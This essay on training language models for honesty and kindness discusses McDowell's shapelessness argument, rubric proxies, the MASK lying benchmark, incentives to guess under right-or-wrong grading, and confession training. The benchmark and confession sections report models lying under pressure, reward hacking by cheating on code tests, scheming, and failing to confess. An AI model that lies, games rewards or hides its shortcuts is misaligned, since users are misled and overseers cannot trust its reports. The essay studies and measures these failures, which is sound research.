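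The essay defines a "eudaimonic practice", from Aristotle's word for flourishing, as a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards in which actions that score well by the standards reliably, though not always, lead to more actions that score well. An agent who reasons this way tries to raise the total score, but only through high-scoring actions. Kindness qualifies if people can generally make themselves and others kinder by being kind to them. The essay argues that aims such as harmlessness or corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) are brittle when an AI treats them as goals or rules. It expects them to be more stable in an AI that treats them as practices, and holds that such an AI would better withstand training pressures that tend to distort an agent's values.

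Under the definition, honesty is still, in a sense, something to be increased, but the theory limits how it may be increased and rules out the invented expulsion. This is a real difference from maximising, though a smaller one than the slogan suggests. The structure alone also cannot supply the standards for scoring an action as kind. Cruelty can promote itself cruelly too, since bullies make new bullies by bullying. The essay half concedes this when it says that a healthy tiger now tends to produce a healthy tiger five minutes later, and that the same is true of a healthy human. The formula therefore cannot fully define health.

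The theory does give a reason to score how someone performs each action, and not just the honesty or kindness that results. An evaluator who counted how many pupils stopped cheating would rate the teacher highly, but one who asked whether the teacher had acted honestly would not, provided the evaluator could tell that the boy in the story never existed.

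## Whether a value can be replaced by a list of observable features

Anyone who scores how an action was performed needs observable signs that it was honest or kind. If McDowell was right that no list of such signs can settle whether an act was kind, then writing a longer and more careful list will never fully correct for misleading signs.

### McDowell's argument

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes a kind person as someone who behaves kindly when the situation calls for it, and for that reason. If they needed some further incentive, such as a good reputation, their action would not count as kindness. McDowell therefore thinks of kindness as a sensitivity, something like an ability to see what a situation requires.

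McDowell argues that gentleness with others' feelings doesn't fully describe that ability, because an action will sometimes upset one person when what matters is that somebody else has a right to it. For example, promoting the employee who earned it may disappoint another. Someone who was merely gentle would get this wrong, so a kind person must also recognise when fairness comes first. Since the concerns of any virtue can turn up in any situation, McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. A complete list for kindness would then have to cover all good conduct.

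That conclusion depends on his premise that a genuine virtue never leads to wrong action. Many people would say that a manager who promoted the wrong person to spare their feelings was kind but unfair. If "kindness" is used in this ordinary sense, its list of features could be shorter, but a developer who wants good behaviour would still have to cover fairness somewhere.

McDowell takes from Aristotle the idea that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He argues that however thoughtfully someone drew up a code, they would meet cases where applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. This could happen without any change of mind, because no formula ever captured what they thought. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability of morality.

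In a paper of 1981, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", McDowell described how this could be so even though values depend on facts. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If one act is kind and another is not, they must also differ in some non-evaluative way.
2. This guarantees a difference between kind acts and other acts. It does not guarantee that the kind acts resemble one another.
3. So somebody could describe every kind act so far in neutral terms, and there might still be no neutral way of grouping just those acts together.
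4. In that case, a person without the concept of kindness could not use the descriptions to classify new acts. Inventing a neutral word for the group would not help, because only people who already understood "kind" could learn it.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn named this idea "shapelessness". Väyrynen (2014) points out in *Shapelessness in Context* that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. The third step is only that there might be no common pattern. Roberts (2011) concedes in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that nobody has a conclusive argument for shapelessness, but adds that nobody has one against it either. Much of its appeal comes from examples.

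### A list that keeps needing repairs

Suppose an outsider without the concept of kindness notes down which acts people call kind. After seeing someone lend a coat and someone else share chocolate with a child, the outsider writes "gives a person something they want". Väyrynen quotes the next two cases from the philosopher Simon Kirchin. Because chocolate might rot a child's teeth, it can also be kind to refuse her some when she desperately wants it, so the outsider adds "unless it would damage their health". But if somebody then hurts the child's feelings, sharing the chocolate becomes kinder despite the risk to her teeth, and the outsider has to qualify the health exception too.

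The rubric for the headache reply has the same problem. Suppose another person describes the same three-day headache, says that everyone keeps telling them how frightening it must be, and asks for just the facts. A reply that gives all the medical information and advice without mentioning the fear scores 0.80 (12 of 15 points), while the careful reply, which opens with sympathy, scores 1.00. Yet the plain reply is kinder, because it respects what the person asked for. The developer could change the item to "acknowledges the fear unless asked not to". But if a third person asked for just the facts after asking the same question four times since midnight, a kind reader would probably mention the fear.

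Each of these repairs is easy to state, so no single case proves that kindness is shapeless. Someone who believes in a pattern could say that all the verdicts follow from one principle, such as giving people what they need and not just what they ask for. McDowell's defenders can answer that "need" is itself an evaluative word, and that working out what this person needs takes the same judgement as working out what would be kind. Roberts suggests that people who hold this view will count even "suffering" as evaluative. Counting more words as evaluative makes shapelessness more likely to be true but less informative about checklists, because a checklist can contain the word "suffering".

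### Whether learning a word requires a pattern

In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to McDowell's line of thought. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new acts. They argued that learners must therefore recognise something that the examples share, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can state it. The shared pattern could be a disjunction. For example, perhaps every game has at least one feature from some fixed set, although Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common beyond overlapping resemblances.

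They also argued that whether a word applies to something depends on what that thing is like. Similar cases therefore call for similar verdicts unless someone can point to a relevant difference, which is why people challenge defenders of abortion to explain why they oppose infanticide. If right acts had no natural features in common, speakers would have no pattern to respond to, and it would be incredible that they used the word "right" so consistently.

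Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, tries to show that both arguments against shapelessness fail, but not that shapelessness is true. Tsu borrows one reply from Jay Garfield, who held that a pattern would have to be short and clear for limited minds to learn it. Nobody has produced a short, clear pattern for "game", let alone for "right". This reply is weak, since people easily learn to recognise a friend's voice without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

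Tsu does better by pointing to other ways of learning a word. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they do penguins, which suggests that they rely on features of typical birds rather than a feature that all birds share. John Horty, who studies the logic of everyday reasoning, holds that people learn defaults such as "birds fly" and also learn when to drop them. If they hear that Tweety is a bird, they infer that Tweety flies, but they withdraw the inference if they then hear that Tweety is a penguin. People could learn "kind" in either way even if kind acts had no single feature in common.

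The pattern might also lie in how people react rather than in the acts. Tsu describes a grown man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his elderly parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they counted as filial piety. McDowell, following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, thinks speakers agree on how to use such terms because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what is funny or outrageous.

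Tsu answers the charge of messiness with the example of jade. People consistently call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", even though the two minerals have different chemical compositions. Tsu adds that whether two things count as similar depends on the measure of similarity, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith never supplied one.

The jade example shows that a word can work without a unifying feature, but it does not show that lists fail. A geologist who cared nothing for jade could still sort it perfectly with a list of two minerals. Tsu dismisses "either jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial kind of pattern, and a philosopher looking for the principle behind morality might agree, but the list would serve a developer well as a proxy. A machine could also use a set of typical examples together with a measure of closeness. The learnability reply therefore seems right up to a point. If people with finite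 brains apply "kind" to new cases in a stable way, something finite about the cases and the people must account for it, though a description of it may be long and may have to cover more than the acts themselves.

### What shapelessness would commit someone to

Roberts argues that people who accept shapelessness, and who deny that words like "tactful" break down into a neutral description plus approval, must also accept holism and particularism. Holism is the view that a feature which makes one act tactful may do nothing for another, or even make it tactless. For example, slipping away from a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting a speaker is impolite, but it may be tactful if it saves them from a blunder. Particularism, for Roberts, means that there are no true and useful general principles about what an act has to be like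 to be tactful.

These commitments are compatible with rough descriptions. Roberts allows that tact may generally have something to do with concern for other people's feelings, so a list could be right most of the time even if tact were shapeless. Roberts also distinguishes the claim that an outsider could never find a neutral pattern from the claim that finding one would be very hard. Some philosophers hold that definite neutral features lie behind every correct use of "tactful", but that people who don't share the evaluation would be unlikely to spot them. An outsider's failure to learn the word would fit both views.

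Two acts might share all their own non-evaluative features and yet only one be tactful, because their surroundings differ. Roberts concludes that the same verdict is guaranteed only if the entire worlds around the two acts also share their non-evaluative features. McDowell's first step would then hold for whole worlds, but not for acts considered by themselves.

Graders judge a chatbot's replies more or less in isolation. Suppose two people send identical messages about a headache, but one of them has agreed with a therapist to stop seeking reassurance. The same warm reply could comfort one and set the other back, and no grader could tell which from the text. Even if kindness followed a perfectly simple pattern, the grader would still lack this information about the person.

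### Whether values are special

Väyrynen argues that if evaluative words are shapeless, many other words are too. It may be impossible to say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" and "red". Biologists classify bodily structures that can stay the same when the genes or processes behind them change. It follows at most that none of these things can be reduced to something else, which is not a problem specific to values.

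Väyrynen is arguing against philosophers who draw large conclusions about ethics from shapelessness, but the comparison is also mildly encouraging for people who want to measure values. Doctors assess pain without a neutral definition of it, and computer programs find horses in photographs without being given a definition of a horse.

Väyrynen also points out that the standard for applying many words depends on the context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee can be very different ages, so we shouldn't expect all old things to share an age. Once the conversation is clearly about redwoods, anyone can apply the relevant standard. Väyrynen thinks that many evaluative words work like this. If a hiring committee has agreed that clarity and originality matter more than rigour, it has a decent chance of predicting which other candidates will count as good philosophers by that standard.

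If kindness is similar, a list of features for one prompt could succeed where a list for all prompts would fail. That is a reason to prefer rubrics written for single prompts to general principles. But whoever writes each rubric has to understand kindness to get it right, so this approach moves the judgement from the grader to the writer of the rubric.

### Chang's objection to proxies

Ruth Chang, a philosopher who holds Oxford's chair of jurisprudence, made a related argument about AI in a February 2025 talk, reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. She criticised the assumption, which she calls "values proxy", that designers can always achieve an evaluative goal by pursuing a non-evaluative stand-in across a wide range of circumstances. Her example is a hiring algorithm that looks for applicants whose CVs closely match those of current staff. It may mark down good applicants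 because they belong to different demographic groups from current staff. Chang holds that such proxies necessarily fail over a wide range of circumstances, and that current AI design therefore guarantees long-term misalignment even if its short-term results are impressive.

The hiring example shows only that resemblance to current staff is a poor proxy for being good at a job, and one poor proxy is little evidence that every proxy must fail. Chang says that proxies must fail because of the nature of value. Shapelessness would be a reason of this kind, but McDowell defended it only as a possibility.

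Chang's alternative is "value-based" AI, which would mostly avoid non-evaluative proxies and process evaluative facts directly. She thinks it would have to be "small AI", with specialised systems for distinct normative problems. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes her possible design as a hybrid of machine learning and symbolic systems (programs that manipulate explicit rules and categories). *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project led by Chang that uses toy models. In one application, programmers would give recruitment software evaluative criteria. The software would pass hard choices to a hiring committee, whose answers would also shape its later behaviour.

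Chang calls a choice hard when neither option is better and the two are not equal either, and she describes such options as "on a par". Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains the usual test with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the options were equal, being able to contribute slightly more to the war would settle the choice. It clearly wouldn't, so they are not equal. A rubric that adds up points cannot represent this, because two totals are either equal or one is higher. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that how the options compare in a hard choice never justifies flipping a coin, and that machines should recognise hard choices so that people can make them.

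Most of the objections concern hard choices. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer asked whether an AI would go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang compared such an AI to well-meaning parents who decide what career their child should have. Their decisions may not be bad, but a child who always went along with them would give up something important. That is a good reason for people to make their own hard choices, but it is no reason to think the AI would misjudge the easy ones.

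The blogger Stephen Downes objects that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, and asks what human values are supposed to be. Chang can accept the first point, since her complaint is about how systems compare options, not how many they consider. The question is harder for her, because somebody has to choose the evaluative criteria. Wang agrees with Chang that systems designed as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices, but complains that Chang does not specify which kind of AI she means, says little about language models, and does not explain why AI must meet a demand that nobody made of earlier computers. Wang also finds no constructive proposal in Chang's work, though the recruitment project at least begins to supply one.

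A difficulty for Chang's claim about proxies is how a machine would obtain evaluative facts. A program that looks for reliable candidates still receives CVs, references and interview transcripts. Either a person reads them and enters a verdict, or the program infers reliability from the text and so relies on observable features. People also have only what they see and hear to go on, and they often judge kindness well. So non-evaluative evidence cannot be the whole problem, and much depends on how someone uses it.

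### Practical wisdom

Aristotle called the ability to judge well what to do *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Aristotelians claim that it cannot be reduced to learned rules such as "comfort people who are afraid". These rules have exceptions, which a wise person can recognise. A further rule about when to make exceptions would have exceptions of its own. On this view, people acquire practical wisdom through upbringing and guided practice, until responding well becomes second nature. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* explains that for Aristotle practical wisdom also unites the ethical virtues, which fits McDowell's argument that kindness requires a sense of fairness.

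McDowell adds that a virtuous person does not judge by weighing reasons. When courage requires them to stand firm, the reason to do so "silences" the danger, which then counts as no reason to run away, not even an outweighed one. An honest doctor might similarly see a patient's longing for certainty as no reason to claim certainty. Summed rubrics work differently, because a false promise only subtracts from the credit for everything else. Letting a confirmed fault cancel all other credit comes closer to silencing, but somebody has to decide in advance which faults do this, whereas McDowell's virtuous person sees it in the situation.

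A sceptic may reply that moral education also works through examples, so a child whose parents have corrected them a thousand times has surely learned some regularity, even if nobody can state it. McDowell responds with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2, writes the right numbers as far as 1000, and then continues with 1004 and 1008. The pupil's earlier answers were all consistent with adding 2, so no finite run of correct answers can prove that someone has understood the instruction in the usual way. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic it is a mistake to picture understanding as an inner mechanism that guarantees the right answers. He therefore considers it a prejudice to insist that consistent moral judgement must come from a formula.

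This is a decent defence of people who judge consistently without being able to state a rule. It is a weak argument that machines cannot learn to do the same, because its example is addition, and nobody takes that example to show that calculators can't add.

### Short lists and learned patterns

*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, which discusses simple neural networks that classify moral cases, calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited. McDowell's examples are mainly evidence against surveyable standards. They make it very plausible that any list of neutral features short enough for a person to write and check will misjudge some cases of kindness. This is also true of truthfulness, though to a lesser degree, because a list of features used to check each sentence for accuracy can miss a misleading selection of true statements.

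A large neural network stores what it learns across billions of numbers that nobody can survey. The full shapelessness thesis, as Väyrynen formulates it, rules out even neutral patterns too complex for anyone to state. The chocolate and interruption examples show only that particular short descriptions fail, so they don't establish the full thesis.

A language model is also unlike the outsider in McDowell's argument because it has learned from an enormous number of sentences in which people who have the concept of kindness call things kind, dispute whether they were, and explain why. If the model goes on to classify new acts correctly, a critic of McDowell can say that there was a pattern to find all along, while a defender can say that the model picked up the concept from people who already had it, which is how McDowell thinks anyone learns it. His argument does not rule out either possibility.

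A model that agrees with people on every case they have checked may still not have learned the right thing. Like the pupil who went wrong after 1000, it could disagree with them on the next case, and only evidence about how trained traits generalise can show how likely that is. Competent speakers can also be mistaken about what a word covers, as Väyrynen notes, and a model that copied their verdicts perfectly would copy their mistakes.

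Rubric-based training usually combines a short list with a learned pattern. The rubric is easy to read in full, but a language model usually applies it, and interprets each item using what it has learned about how people use the words. If someone asks for just the facts and the reply gushes with sympathy, the model might therefore withhold the point for "acknowledges the fear". However, it could not reward a plain reply for respecting the request unless the rubric had an item for that.

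## Truthfulness as a training target

A truthfulness score can stand for several different things, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. Truthfulness still seems easier to train for than kindness, because a grader can look up a factual claim but has to decide what kindness requires before grading it.

### Four questions behind one score

Suppose the person with the three-day headache asks whether a brain tumour could be the cause, and a chatbot replies only that headaches are a common symptom of brain tumours. The reply is true, but it will probably leave the person thinking a tumour is much more likely than it is. Many people with brain tumours get headaches, but very few people with headaches have brain tumours, and a frightened reader can easily confuse the two. A grader who checked the reply sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong.

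A statement is true if it matches the world, and honest if the speaker believes it. Someone who reads out last year's train timetable in good faith is honest but wrong. Someone who makes up a departure time to get rid of a stranger is dishonest, even if a train happens to leave at that time.

Calibration is the match between a speaker's stated confidence and their accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can judge this from a single forecast. Good calibration also takes little knowledge. A forecaster who gave the long-run average chance of rain every day would be well calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which days were more likely to be wet.

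The tumour reply leaves the listener with a false belief. What listeners end up believing is arguably what matters most in a source of information, but developers can't measure it by asking them whether an answer was convincing, because wrong answers can persuade people too. The rubric for the headache reply would catch this fault because it has an item for saying that tumours are a rare cause of headache. A general instruction to check the facts would not have been enough, so whoever wrote that item had to foresee what a frightened reader might infer.

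### Why truth looked easier to check than honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed holding AI systems to a standard of truth instead of honesty. It defines a truthful system as one that says only what is true, and an honest system as one that says only what it believes. An evaluator can check truth by comparing a statement with the world, but checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and it is not clear what it means for an AI system to believe something. The paper also decided against a standard based on harm, because an evaluator would have to trace a statement's effects long after the conversation, and some victims never realise they were deceived.

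Their other argument is that training might change what a system believes. Suppose training rewards a system for making a certain false statement, but penalises it for saying anything it does not believe. The system could earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". For example, a sales chatbot might come to believe that its company's vacuum cleaners never break. The chatbot would then pass every honesty check but still fail a check for truth.

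Since no system can be right about everything, *Truthful AI* proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard could rise as systems improved.

Evans and colleagues thought that a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest as well. This seems right, but a system that is only mostly truthful may not be. If a chatbot's statements are true 95% of the time, the other 5% could be mistakes or lies, and more knowledge would correct only the mistakes. Truth also becomes harder to check once a system knows more than its graders. Evans and colleagues compare such graders to a hunter-gatherer trying to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

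*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early test of truthfulness, contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The questions cover health, law, finance and other subjects. GPT-3, for instance, tended to repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues pointed out that this would be expected if models learn false answers by imitating human text, since a better imitator also picks up more of the misconceptions.

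*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that even larger models later reversed the trend. It argues that developers had been mistaking such tests for measures of honesty. A model that has learned more facts will do better on TruthfulQA, even if it is just as willing to say things it knows to be false.

### Telling lies from mistakes

MASK, the test that Ren and colleagues built, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

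1. The model receives a "pressure prompt", which gives it a reason to state something false. The prompt may ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, for instance, or privately supply a fact and encourage it to tell the user a different story.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers neutral questions about the same proposition. If its answers stay consistent, the researchers treat them as its belief. They skip this step where the prompt itself supplies the fact.
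3. A second language model works out which version of the proposition each answer commits to, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. A belief that contradicts the known answer counts as an inaccuracy.

This avoids the worry about machine beliefs by defining a belief as a consistent answer in the absence of pressure. The usual definition of a lie also requires an intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues addressed this by choosing scenarios where somebody could plausibly be misled, but they did not check each answer for intent. A sceptic could say that a model told to write as a company's spokesperson is drafting copy and not lying, though readers of the press release would be just as misinformed.

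The researchers tested 30 models, and the table gives the results for four of them as percentages. The fourth column is what remains after subtracting the honest answers and the lies.

| Model | Stated its belief | Lied | Evaded, or had no clear belief | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
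| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

With a single attempt at each pressure prompt, the lying rate was 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.5% for GPT-4o. When the researchers repeated each prompt ten times and counted any lie, the rates rose to 42.1% and 63.0%, respectively.

Two checks suggest that the labels are fairly reliable. Human labels for 150 examples led to the same verdict as the automated ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier answers were true. Its replies matched the test's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest.

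Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The negative correlation arises partly because MASK counts a model as dishonest only when it contradicts a stable belief, and small models often have none. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative. When they also required honesty on all ten attempts, it disappeared. The safest reading is that making models larger did not make them more honest.

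The scoring rule is a bigger problem for training. The main honesty score is 100% minus the rate of lying, so an evasive answer counts as much as an honest one. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model tested, scores 86.9% and Grok 2 scores 37.0%, even though the two state their beliefs at about the same rate. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its makers defended the rule by arguing that a model that always evades has told no lies. That is a fair description of lying, but a model trained to raise the score could learn to dodge questions, including those from people who need an answer about emergency symptoms.

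MASK also explicitly excludes deception by omission, so it would pass the chatbot that mentions only that headaches are a common symptom of tumours.

### MASK scores since 2025

On Scale Labs' official *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unreleased examples, the top models score about 96%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72%, and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scores 45%. Scale Labs reports that evasive answers and unclear beliefs make up about 25 to 35% of responses across models. If that also holds for the leaders, they state their beliefs in 61 to 71% of cases rather than 96%. The forum post *smarter models lie less* complains about this and asks why the leaderboard doesn't simply rank models by how often they are honest.

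*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of tests that Anthropic published in April 2026, reports MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the improvement over early models may reflect how the prompts were written. Contributors wrote them to trip up a particular set of 2024 models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so those models were bound to do badly. A later model with the same tendencies might do somewhat better because the prompts weren't written to trip it up.

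Deliberate training probably accounts for more. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that training the model to be honest reduced deception, which the company defines much as MASK does. Ren and colleagues had likewise suspected that differences in honesty came from developers' design decisions and fine-tuning, not just general ability. In their experiments, even adding an instruction to be honest improved the scores of two small Llama models by 8.8% and 12.2%.

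This would explain why researchers disagree about the trend. The forum post argues that more capable models lie less, though it concedes that the correlation is not very strong. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven newer models and found that most still fitted the old pattern, in which more computation goes with more lying. Two were much more honest than the pattern predicts, and were also among the most accurate. If honesty depends on how each developer trains its models, there is no reason to expect one trend for all of them.

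Honesty does not necessarily improve from one model to the next, even at a single company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false, if it judges that the falsehood would do little harm. But it is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has finished a task. A single average score for honesty would hide these opposite changes.

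### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most users are more familiar with confident errors than with lies. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The result holds even if the text contains no errors. False answers are still avoidable, because later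 training could teach the model to say "I don't know".

They argue that most tests discourage this. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave nothing for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. A student who gets one point for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one should never leave a blank. Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. Its average score from guessing is

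$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

while "I don't know" earns 0. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, beats admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs 3 points, guessing earns an average of

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

and the model does better to abstain. In general, if the model's chance of being right is $p$ and an error costs $k$ points, guessing beats abstaining when

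$$p - (1-p)k > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75. A developer who wants answers only above some confidence level $t$ can therefore set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. That gives 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. Suppose a policy gives ten answers to one question, of which three are right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Under right-or-wrong grading, the average is 0.3. "I don't know" and the wrong answers all score 0, so the update makes them less likely. If each wrong answer instead scores −3, the average is −1.5. "I don't know" is now 1.5 points above the average, the right answers are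 2.5 above it, and the wrong ones are 1.5 below. The update then makes both the right answers and "I don't know" more likely.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the confidence threshold in each question. They think more dedicated hallucination tests would achieve little while the benchmarks that determine leaderboard positions reward bluffing. With an explicit threshold, a model can adjust how readily it answers, so that it guesses freely in a quiz but abstains when unsure about a drug dose. Evaluators can check this by comparing its errors at different thresholds, even if it never states its confidence as a percentage.

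Guessing also explains how a model can know more and yet mislead people more often. Take two invented models that answer 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Bold model | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The bold model is more accurate by the usual measure, with 60 right answers to the cautious model's 50. But when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 75% of the time (30 out of 40), compared with 40% for the cautious model (20 out of 50). Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives both a score of 30.

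Results from 2026 are similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but invented facts slightly more often. The company also found a surprising number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 when answering from memory, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had about the same net score. The article *Behold Mythos!* notes that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among tested models for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, but 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance.

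Models can also learn to say when they are unsure. On a deliberately hard set of questions in 12 languages, Mythos Preview said it was unsure 55.2% of the time and answered wrongly 12.1% of the time, the lowest error rate of the models compared in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Right-or-wrong grading would give it no credit for the times it said it was unsure. These results don't show how much of the remaining overconfidence comes from the grading, because measuring that would require training the same model under both rules. But the incentive to guess follows from the arithmetic of right-or-wrong grading, and removing it has little downside.

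A penalty for errors is still a proxy. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never says anything false, and under a harsh enough penalty it will outscore a well-informed model that makes occasional mistakes. The right penalty also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Getting a birthday wrong usually does little harm, but wrongly telling someone that sudden weakness on one side is harmless could kill them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal penalty would reflect such harms, but they consider this impractical. They also accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories. The best answer about a headache is often hedged, such as "it's probably tension or migraine", and those three categories can't capture that uncertainty.

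### Rewarding honest confessions

When a model cuts corners, it may be able to report this even if the person reading its answer may have no way of finding out. GPT-4o, for example, often admitted its MASK lies once it was no longer under pressure to lie. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) describes a training method that builds on this possibility. After the model answers a request, it is asked for a "confession", a report that lists the instructions it was meant to follow, assesses whether it kept to their letter and spirit, and mentions any doubts.

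A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated to make its code pass a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating, and gets more for admitting it. The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to get a high score for the confession. This is plausible, since an honest model doesn't have to invent a cover story that fits the evidence.

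The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke invented facts, broken instructions, reward hacking and scheming. When the model misbehaved, it often confessed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to more than a fifth of the breaches.

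OpenAI presents the work as a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it. They also depend on the model recognising that it has done something wrong. If a chatbot has learned a false statistic about brain tumours and sincerely repeats it, its confession won't mention the error. Confession training therefore targets honesty and can't replace fact-checking.

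The confession score is also a proxy. If the grader can't detect a well-hidden shortcut, it will reward a false denial as honest, and training will strengthen the denial. Keeping the two rewards separate is also hard in practice. A developer who learns from confessions that a model has been cheating will want to penalise the cheating, but lowering the reward for every answer the model confesses to again gives the model a reason to hide what it did.

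## Kindness as a training target

Kindness is concern for someone's good, and it sometimes means telling them things they would rather not hear. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can be concerned about anyone, but a developer can still want it to reply as a caring person would. In practice, the developer has to train it on outward signs of concern, usually warm wording, validation (telling people that their feelings or choices make sense) and the recipient's approval.

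These signs are only indicators of concern, and a person can be concerned without showing them. If someone describes sudden weakness on one side of their body over the phone, a friend who interrupts with "Hang up and call an ambulance" is being kind, even if it sounds brusque.

### Why graders see the signs more easily

A grader can see warm wording in a response but mostly can't tell from the text what would be good for the person, because that depends on facts the person left out and on what happens to them afterwards. A user can give a thumbs-up within seconds, whereas bad advice about a marriage may take years to do its damage, and the developer will probably never hear of it. Concern for the person is also hard to detect when the truth is welcome. An honest adviser and a flatterer will both praise a sound business plan, so a grader could tell them apart only by seeing what each would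 say about a bad one.

Automated measures of warmth have a similar limitation. SocioT Warmth uses a small language model to estimate how likely a text would be after words such as "My friend said", compared with "The stranger said". *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with people's ratings of which of two replies was more empathetic. SocioT Warmth matched those ratings 31% of the time, compared with 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge. The comparison is a little unfair because SocioT Warmth was not designed to measure empathy, but the result is a reason not to treat warmth and empathy as the same.

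In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) use a "deletion test" to separate comfort from help. Raters mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and judge whether a complete reply remains. Suppose someone who has lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. If the reply only tells them to take their time and lean on friends, almost nothing remains, whereas advice to file for unemployment benefits today would remain. In 130 scenarios where a hard fact blocked what the user wanted, the 18 models tested had failure rates from 0% to 37.7%.

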